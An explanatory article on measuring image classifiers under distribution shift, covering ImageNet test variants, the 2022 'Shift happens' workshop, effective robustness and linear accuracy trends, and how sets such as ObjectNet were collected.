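# Crowdsourced metrics and test sets beyond ImageNet for measuring distribution shift

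## ImageNet, distribution shift and the 2022 call for shared test sets

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, choosing from a fixed list of classes. For more than a decade, researchers have compared classifiers mainly by their accuracy on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet's test photographs come from the same source as its training photographs, so this accuracy measures how well a classifier handles pictures similar to those it was trained on. Outside the laboratory, a classifier may be given different pictures, such as photographs taken through a fogged lens, drawings, or pictures of animals that are not among its classes. Distribution shift is the general name for such a difference between a model's training data and the data on which people test or use it. In July 2022, a workshop at the International Conference on Machine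 Learning (ICML), one of the field's main yearly conferences, asked researchers to contribute test sets and metrics for distribution shift to a single open-source suite.

### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

ImageNet began as an attempt to illustrate most English nouns. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, which come from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. The organisers picked 1,000 of these categories for a yearly competition, and the 2012 version of that subset is what people usually mean by "ImageNet". No class contains another, though some are very similar (120 are breeds of dog). The training set has 1,281,167 images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and the validation set has 50,000, or 50 per class. The organisers keep the labels of a further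 100,000 test images hidden, and most papers report accuracy on the validation set instead.

A classifier scores each of the 1,000 classes and predicts the one with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that prediction matches the label. With 50,000 images, each image counts for 0.002 of a percentage point, and one of the best models of 2018, at 82.9%, got about 41,450 right. The competition used a more lenient measure, top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if its label is among the five highest-scoring classes. It did so because every image has only one label, even when it shows several things. An image labeled "strawberry" may also contain an apple. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the two measures ranked the competition's entries in the same order.

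The validation photographs are new to the classifier but are the same kind of photograph it was trained on. To build ImageNet, the organisers queried image search engines with each class name and its synonyms, in English and in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian translation, and paid workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to confirm what each picture showed. They gathered another 150,000 photographs for the competition by the same method. On ImageNet's challenge page (2012), they said that a random 50,000 of these formed the validation set and promised to remove any duplicates of training images.

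Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, spell out the assumption behind every test-set score. Researchers want to know a classifier's error rate over a whole distribution D of images and their labels. They cannot compute that, so they draw a finite test set from D and measure the error rate on it instead. A low error rate on the test set is a reason to expect few errors on future examples from D, but not on examples from a different distribution, unless a further argument connects the two. Accuracy on the ImageNet validation set counts as in-distribution accuracy because the validation images come from the same source as the training images.

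*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the gap with sea turtles, which people tend to photograph in the sea, and tortoises, which they tend to photograph on land. A classifier could separate the two by background and ignore the shell and feet. This shortcut does not lower accuracy on a validation set from the same source, because the turtles there are in the sea as well. It fails only on a tortoise in the water. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports errors of this type in real ImageNet classifiers, based on a review of tens of thousands of photographs that had fooled them. The classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and dumpsters with garbage trucks.

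Accuracy can fall even on a new test set built by carefully repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, using uploads from a similar period and the old labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across the models they tested (one model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%), and random sampling could explain only about one point. How much of the drop is due to the models is open to dispute. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) cites a later reanalysis that found statistical biases in how the new set was built and estimated a drop of only 3.6 points after correcting for them.

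### Four ways in which the data can change

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) defines dataset shift as any difference between training and testing in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of images X and labels Y. This distribution can be factored as P(Y|X)P(X) or as P(X|Y)P(Y), and each of the two textbook kinds of shift holds one factor fixed.

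In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), changes, but P(Y|X) does not, so any given image would still get the same label. For example, ImageNet's annotators had instructions to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings, so the training set contains few cartoons. A cartoon lighthouse would look different from most training images, but a person would still call it a lighthouse.

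In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. Each class looks as it always did and only the frequencies move. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of house cats and 60% of lynxes right. On a test set with equal numbers of both, its accuracy is 75%. Install it in a garden where 99 of every 100 visitors are house cats and its accuracy rises to 89.7%, with no change in the classifier or in what either animal looks like. (ImageNet has a mild label shift built in, since the training classes differ in size and the validation classes do not.)

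Subpopulation shift concerns groups within a class. Wang and colleagues give the example of a training set in which every cat is indoors and a user who needs to recognise a cat outdoors. Technically this is covariate shift, but it deserves its own name because it is easy to miss in an average score. If outdoor cats make up 5% of the cats in a test set, a classifier that misses all of them can still score 95% on cats. At the 2022 workshop, Weixin Liang, Xinyu Yang and James Zou presented *MetaShift*, which sorts natural photographs of 410 classes into 12,868 sets by context, such as cats with cars, so that the surroundings can vary while the class stays the same.

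Finally, a picture may show something outside the list of classes. ImageNet has a class for triceratops but none for Tyrannosaurus rex. A standard classifier has no "none of these" option, so it returns whichever of the 1,000 classes scores highest. Accuracy is not a useful measure here because every possible answer is wrong, but one can measure whether the classifier's confidence is lower on such pictures than on ordinary ones. Flagging them is the task of out-of-distribution detection. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built a test for it, ImageNet-O, from 2,000 pictures of unlisted things that a ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, had confidently assigned to some ImageNet class. They describe this as a shift in the "label distribution", meaning that new labels appear. This differs from label shift, in which the labels stay the same but their frequencies change.

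### Natural shifts, synthetic shifts and the usual test sets

A shifted test set is a labelled set that comes from a different source or process than the training data but contains classes the model knows. Its builders can look for suitable images or make them. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test set relies only on unmodified images, and synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness. A photograph of a harbour in real fog belongs to a natural shift, while a clear photograph with computed fog added belongs to a synthetic one. Images from a 3D renderer or a generative model are also synthetic in a slightly wider sense of the word. A cartoon of a lighthouse counts as natural as long as nobody produced it by altering a photograph for the test.

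Synthetic shifts have exact definitions, and anyone can apply them to any image at any strength. Natural shifts are closer to what users encounter, but they tend to change several things at once, such as the year, camera and place, with no record of which changed. The choice between them matters because robustness to one may not carry over to the other. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts at most weakly predicted robustness to natural ones. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues disagree in part. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that performance on simulated blur tracked performance on real blur.

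I would not read these as flatly contradictory results, because the second group's other data suggest how both can hold.

Error rates on photographs of shop fronts roughly doubled when the pictures came from France instead of North America, and none of the tested methods for training on artificially altered images helped much. Simulated blur may approximate real blur well without showing how a model will handle photographs of unfamiliar streets.

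Six variants of the ImageNet test come up again and again:

- ImageNet-V2 is the set of 10,000 new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected by repeating the original procedure.
- ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, consists of the validation photographs under 15 algorithmic corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five severities each.
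- ImageNet-A, from Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, has 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes, all of which fooled ResNet-50 classifiers.
- ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, has 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, among them paintings, embroidery, toys and tattoos.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang and colleagues, has sketch-like images and matches the validation set in its classes and approximate size.
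- ObjectNet, from Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, shows objects against random backgrounds, in random rotations and from random viewpoints; 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.

A score on one of these sets needs a baseline from the same classes. ImageNet-A covers 200 classes, and standard classifiers usually reach 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet photographs of those classes. A DenseNet-121, another standard network, gets around 2% on ImageNet-A. The sets also differ in how far they are from the original. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues computed the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections as encoded by a neural network. The distance was about 0.99 between ImageNet's own validation and test sets, and about 50 between either of them and ImageNet-A.

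Few of the test sets isolate one kind of shift. Djolonga and colleagues classify most of them as covariate shift, except ObjectNet, where clutter can make the correct label ambiguous. They add that ImageNet-A has a strong selection bias because its creators chose images that one type of model misclassified.

### The workshop of 22 July 2022

The workshop, "Shift happens: Crowdsourcing metrics and test datasets beyond ImageNet", met in the Baltimore Convention Center and online, according to the *ShiftHappens Workshop Schedule* (2022). Its organisers were Roland S. Zimmermann, Julian Bitterwolf, Evgenia Rusak, Steffen Schneider, Matthias Bethge, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Hein.

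In *Shift happens*, their announcement of the workshop, Zimmermann, Bitterwolf and colleagues criticized popular shifted test sets such as ImageNet-C and ObjectNet because scores on them correlate strongly with accuracy on clean ImageNet. Taori and colleagues had supplied much of the evidence for this pattern. On the workshop's site, ICML's *Shift happens* (2022), Zimmermann and colleagues also complained that researchers still evaluated models largely on ImageNet itself or on "simulated or isolated distribution shifts".

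The strong correlation behind the first complaint does not mean that models cope well with shifted data, since a ranking of models can survive a fall of any size in their scores. *ObjectNet* reports a fall of 40–45% in performance relative to other benchmarks. The complaint is that when in-distribution accuracy already predicts a score, running the test reveals little new about the model. The correlation could even be taken as good news. Recht and colleagues found that each point of accuracy gained on the old validation set corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on their new one, so improving ImageNet accuracy seems to help at least under small shifts. The organisers concluded instead that clean ImageNet does not test generalisation to shifted data, and that the field therefore needed harder test sets that probe different aspects of it. The correlation does not establish this, because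 it would also be expected if the things that make a model accurate on ImageNet make it robust too. Whatever the explanation, though, a test with a predictable result is of little help in choosing between models.

The second complaint is about realism, and a test set can avoid one complaint but still be open to the other. Models may rank exactly the same on real photographs from a new source as they do on ImageNet, while an artificial distortion may change the ranking but never occur outside the test.

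The organisers sought to remedy this by bringing together three research communities. Robustness researchers typically take a finished model and measure its performance on shifted images of known classes. Domain adaptation researchers usually have labelled images from the original setting and unlabelled images from the new one, and use both to adjust the model. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection try to identify objects that belong to no known class. The organisers planned to run tests from all three fields on current and future models and publish scorecards for robustness, calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), detection of unknown objects and consistency. Accepted contributions would go into one open-source package, *shifthappens*.

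The call listed four focus topics. For robustness to domain shifts, the organisers wanted labelled images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and they especially encouraged shifts of practical relevance. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing, by Tiago Salvador and Adam Oberman, fit that description. For out-of-distribution detection, the organisers wanted images without any object from the 1,000 classes, and labels were optional. The third topic, new robustness datasets, covered data for less common measurements, such as whether a model's predictions stay consistent or how far it depends on spurious correlations like the sea behind the turtle. For the fourth, new model characteristics, contributors could propose a new way to examine models on an established dataset, without supplying new images. The programme of Zimmermann and colleagues included a short talk whose title suggests such a metric,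 "Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes".

The *Call for Submissions* asked for correct labels, novelty and difficulty for current models. Someone building a test has more to work out, starting with whether it reveals anything that ImageNet accuracy does not. They need to know where the images will come from or how they will be made, whether each image matches its label, and whether the models have already trained on similar images. They also need to decide which metric captures the failure of interest, whether strangers can run the test on their own models, and who will review the contributions and keep them working. Finally, they need to find out whether models that score well on the test also do better in real use.

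## Testing whether a new test set adds anything to ImageNet accuracy

The workshop's organisers complained about test sets on which a model's accuracy can already be predicted from its ImageNet accuracy. To check whether a new test set has this problem, its builders can run many existing models on both it and ImageNet and plot one accuracy against the other. The best-studied plot of this kind is for ImageNet-V2, whose builders tried to change as little as possible from ImageNet.

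### ImageNet-V2 and the cause of its accuracy drop

Researchers had tuned models on the same ImageNet validation images for almost ten years, and Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether this had inflated the scores. They needed new pictures that were about as easy to recognise as the old ones. To measure how easy a picture was, they showed workers on Mechanical Turk grids of 48 pictures for one class and asked them to select the ones that belonged to it. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids included some original validation images, so these were rated under the same conditions. For each class, the team then drew ten new pictures whose selection frequencies followed the distribution among the old ones. For example, if half the old pictures of a class had frequencies between 0.8 and 1, so did half the new ones.

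Accuracy still fell sharply. Write S for the old test set, D for the distribution behind it, S′ and D′ for their new counterparts, and L for a model's error rate. The change in error then splits into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

L(S) − L(D) is the effect of tuning on the test images, and L(D) − L(D′) is the effect of the difference between the two distributions. L(D′) − L(S′) is random sampling error, which is too small to explain the drop.

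Each further point of accuracy on the old set brought about 1.1 points on the new one, so better models lost slightly less. If tuning had caused the drop, each further point should have brought less and less, and later models should have lost the most, because they had the longest history of tuning behind them. The ranking also barely changed. The top model on the old images came third on the new ones, the fourth came first, and AlexNet, a much older network, stayed in 64th place. Tuning could still have lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, as Recht and colleagues concede, and comparing models would not detect that.

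The remaining factor is the difference between the distributions, which depends heavily on how the pictures are chosen. Average accuracy on the matched set was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original on the set of pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points above it on the set of the ten most-selected pictures of each class. All three sets have correct labels, yet average accuracy varies across them about as much as accuracy varies among all the tested convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

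In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue that the matching step made the new pictures harder. A selection frequency based on ten workers is noisy. The old pictures had already passed ImageNet's quality filter, while the Flickr candidates had not, so a candidate's high selection frequency was more likely to be due to luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins to coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, the fair coins that land heads every time match the rigged ones perfectly, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

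They also calculated the size of the effect in a simplified model that uses beta distributions to describe how clear the pictures are. With n workers per picture, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set follows the intended distribution, and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool, whose distribution has parameters α and β. For α = β = 2, the values they use as an illustration, ten workers give a share of 10/14, so 29% of the set would still look like the unfiltered pool.

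To check this on the real pictures, Engstrom and colleagues collected new annotations from 40 workers per picture. The selection frequency averaged 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the original measurements had given 71% for the old and 73% for the new. The new study screened its workers more strictly, which may be why both averages rose, but the original annotations also contain evidence of noise. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching on those annotations with five workers per picture instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise were the cause.

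They then estimated what accuracy would have been if the new pictures had really been as clear as the old. Reweighting by the 40-worker frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard statistical correction for the remaining noise reduced it to 4.6, and an explicit model of the noise reduced it to the 3.6 already mentioned, plus or minus 1.5 points. The last figure depends on the form of that model, but even reweighting alone halves the drop. Anyone who selects test images by a noisy score should therefore measure the score again with fresh annotations after the selection.

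The correction changes how much accuracy models lose, but their ranking is no less predictable. The ranking matters more when deciding whether to build a test set.

### How straight the line is

Taori and colleagues fitted a line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on each shifted test set, using the 78 models in their collection that were trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness. R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. It was 1.00 (after rounding) for ImageNet-V2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. The video set with an R² of 0.83 had only 2,530 images, and its categories did not align well with ImageNet's.

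In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far the pattern extends. They ran over 100,000 evaluations on more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. They trained many of these models on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, because doing so takes little compute, and others on the WILDS collection, whose distribution shifts come from practical applications.

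| Training data | Shifted test set | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repetition of the original collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
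| iWildCam-WILDS, wildlife cameras | New camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, wildlife cameras | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it only along the line relating CIFAR-10 accuracy to CIFAR-10.2 accuracy.

Some shifts produced no such line. In Camelyon17-WILDS, models classify whether a patch of breast tissue contains a tumour, and the shifted test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital. The variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images also gave a weak fit, with an R² of 0.44. When the researchers gave the noise the same covariance as the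 images, so that it varied across pixels the way real images do, R² rose to 0.93, so the presence of noise alone does not explain the weak fit.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a straight line can arise. Every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Plotting accuracy on one test set against accuracy on another with different μ and σ then gives a perfectly straight line if Φ⁻¹ is applied to both axes. Recht and colleagues do not claim that this is the true explanation, but under their model a straight line would mean that the same images are hard for all models and the new set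 merely contains more of them.

Miller and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers on artificial data, provided that the direction of the shift is independent of the models. The linear trend can fail if someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the models. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet and found a bend exactly at the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy. Weaker models score near chance on ImageNet-A. Above the bend, each additional point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A, so later models close the gap quickly. Filtering by one model's mistakes made the set very hard for models of that generation but less hard for better ones.

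### Computing effective robustness

Once there is a line, one can ask whether a particular model lies above it. Taori and colleagues call the vertical distance effective robustness. It takes four steps to compute:

1. Choose baseline models, typically ones with ordinary training on ImageNet, and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy x and shifted accuracy y. Both must cover the same classes.
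2. Convert all accuracies with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit logit(y) = a · logit(x) + b to the baseline models by least squares.
4. Put the new model's x into this equation, convert the result back to a percentage, and subtract it from the accuracy the model actually reached.

The conversion is necessary because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a line on the ordinary scale must fail near that limit. On the logit scale, going from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as large a change as going from 50% to 55%. Miller and colleagues instead use the probit function, the inverse of Φ, for the same purpose.

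Suppose the fit gives a = 0.9 and b = −0.6, and a new model has an in-distribution accuracy of 80%. Its logit is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. The line predicts a logit of 0.9 × 1.386 − 0.6 = 0.648 on the shifted set, which is an accuracy of 65.6%. If the model scores 72% on that set, its effective robustness is 6.4 points.

The correction can reverse the ranking of two models. Taori and colleagues describe one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under the shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy. But on the line above, the expected shifted accuracies are 65.6% and 79.9%, so the first has an effective robustness of +9.4 points and the second −3.9. For someone who wants the most correct answers on the shifted images, the second is still the better choice. Effective robustness helps show whether a training method improved robustness beyond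 raising accuracy in general.

A method can even raise a model's effective robustness while making the model worse. This happens when accuracy falls on both test sets but falls less on the shifted one than the line predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the model's accuracy on the shifted test set with the method minus its accuracy there without it. A useful method should have positive values on both measures.

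### Which models leave the line

Hardly any models did noticeably better on ImageNet-V2 than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions had trained on far more data. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored 2.1 points above its predicted accuracy, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 points above theirs. But a network trained on Google's collection of 300 million images scored 0.23 points below, so extra data did not guarantee a gain. These differences are small for a test set of 10,000 images, where sampling error alone can approach one point.

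The video sets illustrate why relative robustness is needed. For these sets, the researchers took the worst prediction among neighbouring frames that look nearly identical to people. Networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pixels averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one of the sets. But ResNet-50s with this training scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than ordinary ResNet-50s. The specially trained ResNet-50s were more consistent from one frame to the next but less accurate overall.

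ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions, distinguishes training methods that look much the same on ImageNet-V2, even though Taori and colleagues describe it as following the general trend. A model trained on pictures heavily altered with both DeepAugment and AugMix was 11.2 points above the line. One network trained against misleading pixel changes was 22.7 points above it and also gained 5.7 points in relative robustness. The best model trained on extra data was 29.1 points above the line.

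In his doctoral thesis, *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, John Miller (2022) conjectures that the lines come from properties of the benchmark datasets and that new algorithms alone are unlikely to remove the drops. The results on ImageNet-V2 fit that view well. The results on ImageNet-R complicate it, because some changes in training method made a substantial difference without extra data, although they did not close the gap.

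### When the baseline misleads

Effective robustness depends on the models and the test set that define the baseline, and the usual choice favours models trained on data other than ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned pictures. When accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly lie above the ImageNet models and so appear more robust, but the order reverses when accuracy on a YFCC test set replaces ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis.

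The reason is that "in-distribution" is true of only one group at a time. A YFCC model is at a disadvantage on ImageNet's validation images, so the line predicts a low shifted accuracy for it, and the model then beats an unfairly low prediction. Shi and colleagues propose predicting from both accuracies at once:

logit(y) = a₁ · logit(x₁) + a₂ · logit(x₂) + b

With two predictors, accuracy on ImageNet (x₁) and accuracy on the other training source (x₂), the fit is a plane instead of a line. Adding the second predictor makes a large difference for models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web images. Across ImageNet models, LAION models and models trained on both, R² on ImageNet-R rose from 0.216 with ImageNet accuracy alone to 0.982 with both predictors. The LAION models' average effective robustness over four shifted sets fell from 5.96 points to about zero.

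Shi and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP models, which are public versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns from image–caption pairs and can classify images without training on ImageNet. For the models trained on LAION, the average advantage fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, but an advantage of 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. The method also needs a test set for each training source, which nobody outside a company can build if the company keeps its training data private. An advantage near zero means that a model's accuracy on shifted images, which may still be high, can be predicted from its accuracy on images like those in its training data. If the training data include many drawings, for example, good performance on drawings is expected.

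The term "effective robustness" can also cause confusion because it has two definitions. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) uses it for shifted accuracy divided by in-distribution accuracy, and says that this differs from the earlier definition. The two measures can disagree even about models that lie exactly on the baseline. In the worked example above, the line predicts 65.6% shifted accuracy for a model with 80% in-distribution accuracy, and 79.9% for one with 90%. Two models that match these predictions both have an effective robustness of zero in the original sense, but their ratios are 0.82 and 0.89. The ratio therefore rises with general accuracy, an effect the original measure was meant to remove.

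In Ponnock's data, the two measures of robustness can give opposite results. He trained small networks to copy another network's attention maps, which record which image regions draw on which others. Across fifteen runs, the correlation between training length and robustness was +0.978 when robustness was measured as a ratio, but between −0.56 and −0.85, depending on the baseline models, when it was measured as distance from a fitted line. His main comparisons avoid this problem because they use models with equal or nearly equal in-distribution accuracy, which both measures rank in the same order. The check with fitted lines was an afterthought, as he notes, and its 24 models cover a narrow range of accuracies. Still, anyone comparing robustness numbers from different papers should first check which measure each paper uses.

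### Falling lines and spurious cues

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can do worse under shift, so a rising line does not make improving ImageNet accuracy a safe way to improve shifted accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) give examples in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks trained by the makers of Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each many times, for one to ten passes through the data. For most of the networks, the retrained versions with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on images from a hospital not used in training.

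The range of accuracies in this first experiment was narrow, and some of the patterns are visible only on close inspection. To get more variety, Teney and colleagues trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty whenever two of them relied on the same features. The plots then clearly showed shifted accuracy rising with in-distribution accuracy up to a point, after which one rose only as the other fell. The researchers also found some inverse correlation in four of five other datasets, without the penalty.

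Earlier studies could have missed inverse correlations because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained in the ordinary way for ten passes and pooled all ten groups in one plot, the falling trends disappeared and a vertical line remained. Comparing different architectures may not fix this, since they often make similar mistakes. These results show that inverse correlations occur on real data, but not that they are common, and Camelyon17 was already known to lack a clear linear trend. On ImageNet-V2, accuracy rises with ImageNet accuracy across hundreds of models.

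The underlying mechanism also limits what we can infer from a rising line about reliance on spurious cues, such as the sea behind a turtle. Suppose an animal's shape gives the right answer on 85% of images in both test sets, and the background gives it on 95% of in-distribution images. If the background is still right on 88% of the shifted images, a classifier that relies on it beats one that uses shape on both sets, so the plot slopes upward even though the more accurate classifier uses the spurious cue. If the background is right on only 20% of the shifted images, that classifier does far worse than the one that uses shape, and the plot slopes downward. A test set can therefore penalise reliance on a cue only if it makes the cue less reliable than the alternative.

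According to *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a test for spurious cues, existing benchmarks often fail to reverse the spurious links in their training data. One of its examples is FMoW-WILDS, the satellite dataset for which Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.984. The training data link labels to regions of the world, and the test images, which come from later years, do not reverse those links. A model's position on the fitted line shows how well it handles newer satellite images, but it is poor evidence that the model has stopped using region as a shortcut.

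### Capping in-distribution accuracy

Competition organisers can also control for accuracy by capping entrants' in-distribution accuracy. OOD-CV (2022), a challenge with tracks for classification, object detection and 3D pose estimation, did this. In the classification track, a model was valid only if it scored below 91.1% on ordinary test images, and the organisers ranked valid models by their average accuracy on shifted images. They set the limit by training a baseline model five times and adding three standard deviations to its mean accuracy, so the limit is just above what the baseline could plausibly reach by luck.

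Entrants also had to train only on the supplied images, which came from ten categories such as bus and sofa. This removed the problem of different training data that Shi and colleagues describe, and let the organisers choose test images that differed from the training set in one known respect, such as pose, texture, weather or occlusion.

The cap needs no fitted line, so it can be used when there are too few models to fit one. But it can disqualify a method that improves both ordinary and shifted accuracy, even if that is the method a user would want. It also makes no adjustment for ordinary accuracy below the limit, so models at 85% and 91% compete on equal terms. In principle, an entrant could stay under the cap by deliberately giving wrong answers for images that look ordinary. The organisers required prize winners to publish their code or submit it privately so that it could be checked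 for use of outside data, and such a check would probably expose this trick too.

### What a tight line shows about a test set

The shape of the plot is a first indication of what a new test set can contribute. Teney and colleagues distinguish five patterns, four of them from an earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues:

| Pattern across models | Usual cause | What the test set can add |
|---|---|---|
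| Rising line | A mild shift | The size of the common drop, and a baseline for spotting unusual models |
| Vertical line | Several solutions fit the training data equally well | A way to choose between models with equal ImageNet accuracy |
| Flat line at low accuracy | A shift too severe for any of the models | Little, until a model begins to succeed |
| No clear trend | Models settle on solutions of varying quality | Possibly a lot, if the differences are not noise |
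| Falling line | A cue that helps on one set and misleads on the other | Evidence that choosing by ImageNet accuracy picks the wrong model |

A tight rising line means that ImageNet accuracy predicts the new score well for models like those in the plot. The next model may not fall on the line, especially if it has different training data. The line also can't show whether models rely on a spurious cue unless the shifted images make that cue misleading.

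R² can overstate how well ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on a new test set, because it depends on how widely the models' accuracies vary. A line fitted to models with accuracies between 20% and 80% can have an R² close to 1 and still be too imprecise to tell two good models apart. In the comparison of ImageNet and YFCC models by Shi and colleagues, the line for ImageNet-V2 had an R² of 0.990, but its predictions were off by 1.44 percentage points on average. That is more than the difference between many competing models, so anyone building a test set should also look at the errors in percentage points, among models good enough that people would use them.

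Small test sets, mismatched classes and differences between training runs all scatter the points around the line without revealing anything lasting about a model. To check for sampling noise, one can split the shifted images into two random halves and measure how far each model falls above or below the line on each. If models above the line on one half are also above it on the other, the scatter is more than sampling noise. Retraining the models with new random seeds then shows whether a model's difference from the line comes from its training method or from a single run.

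The most useful natural shift for comparing training methods may therefore be one where ordinary models lie close to a line and some other models fall clearly off it. The ordinary models give a precise baseline, and the exceptions show that the test can detect something ImageNet accuracy misses. ImageNet-R comes closer to this than ImageNet-V2. If every available model, including those with unusual training methods and data, falls on the same tight line, more images of the same kind would mainly give a more precise measurement of the drop in accuracy they share.

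## Collecting photographs that differ from ImageNet

ImageNet's photographs come from the web, where people post pictures they want others to see. Most chairs in such pictures stand upright in a room, and few lie on their side on a bathroom floor. Repeating the same kind of search mostly yields similar pictures, which was the goal of ImageNet-V2. The four main ways to get different pictures without altering any are to pay people to take them, keep only web photographs that a model gets wrong, look for other styles, and regroup pictures that already have detailed annotations.

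### Paying people to take photographs

The team behind *ObjectNet* listed 420 common household objects and dropped those that were hard to move, unsafe, private, confusing or rare, which left 313 classes. Workers on Mechanical Turk then photographed the objects in their own homes, guided by a phone app:

1. The app offers ten classes, and the worker picks one they have at home or asks for ten more. It offers rarer objects more often, to keep the classes balanced.
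2. The app picks a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations at random.
3. An animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turns into the required position. The worker poses the object to match and lines it up with the same box on the camera screen.
4. The worker confirms that the picture shows the right object and is not too blurry.

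For almost every class, the app describes the object only in words, because an example picture would lead workers to choose objects that look like it.

The team received 95,824 pictures from 5,982 workers, checked every one and discarded about 48%. Some workers who did not own an object had photographed a picture of it on a screen (23%). Others worked from shared premises, which would have repeated the same backgrounds (20%). Photographing an object took about 1.5 minutes, and pay averaged $10 an hour, or 25 cents a picture. If the rejected pictures earned the same pay, the photography cost about $24,000, or 48 cents for each of the 50,000 pictures in the final set, excluding the cost of the app and the checking.

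Random instructions break the usual link between an object and its surroundings, but only for objects that a worker can pick up and turn, so ObjectNet has no animals, buildings or vehicles on the road. Workers could match a rotation only to within about 20 degrees, and some objects are easier to turn than others, so the real rotations are less evenly spread than the requested ones. ObjectNet also doesn't control an object's colour or material.

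Commissioned photographs are also limited to what the photographers own. GeoDE, a later crowdsourced collection, addresses this by asking people in several regions for photographs of the same kinds of everyday object. Researchers can then compare a model's accuracy between regions, which they cannot do by only randomizing the room and rotation. GeoDE's photographs still come only from people who have a suitable phone and accept this kind of work.

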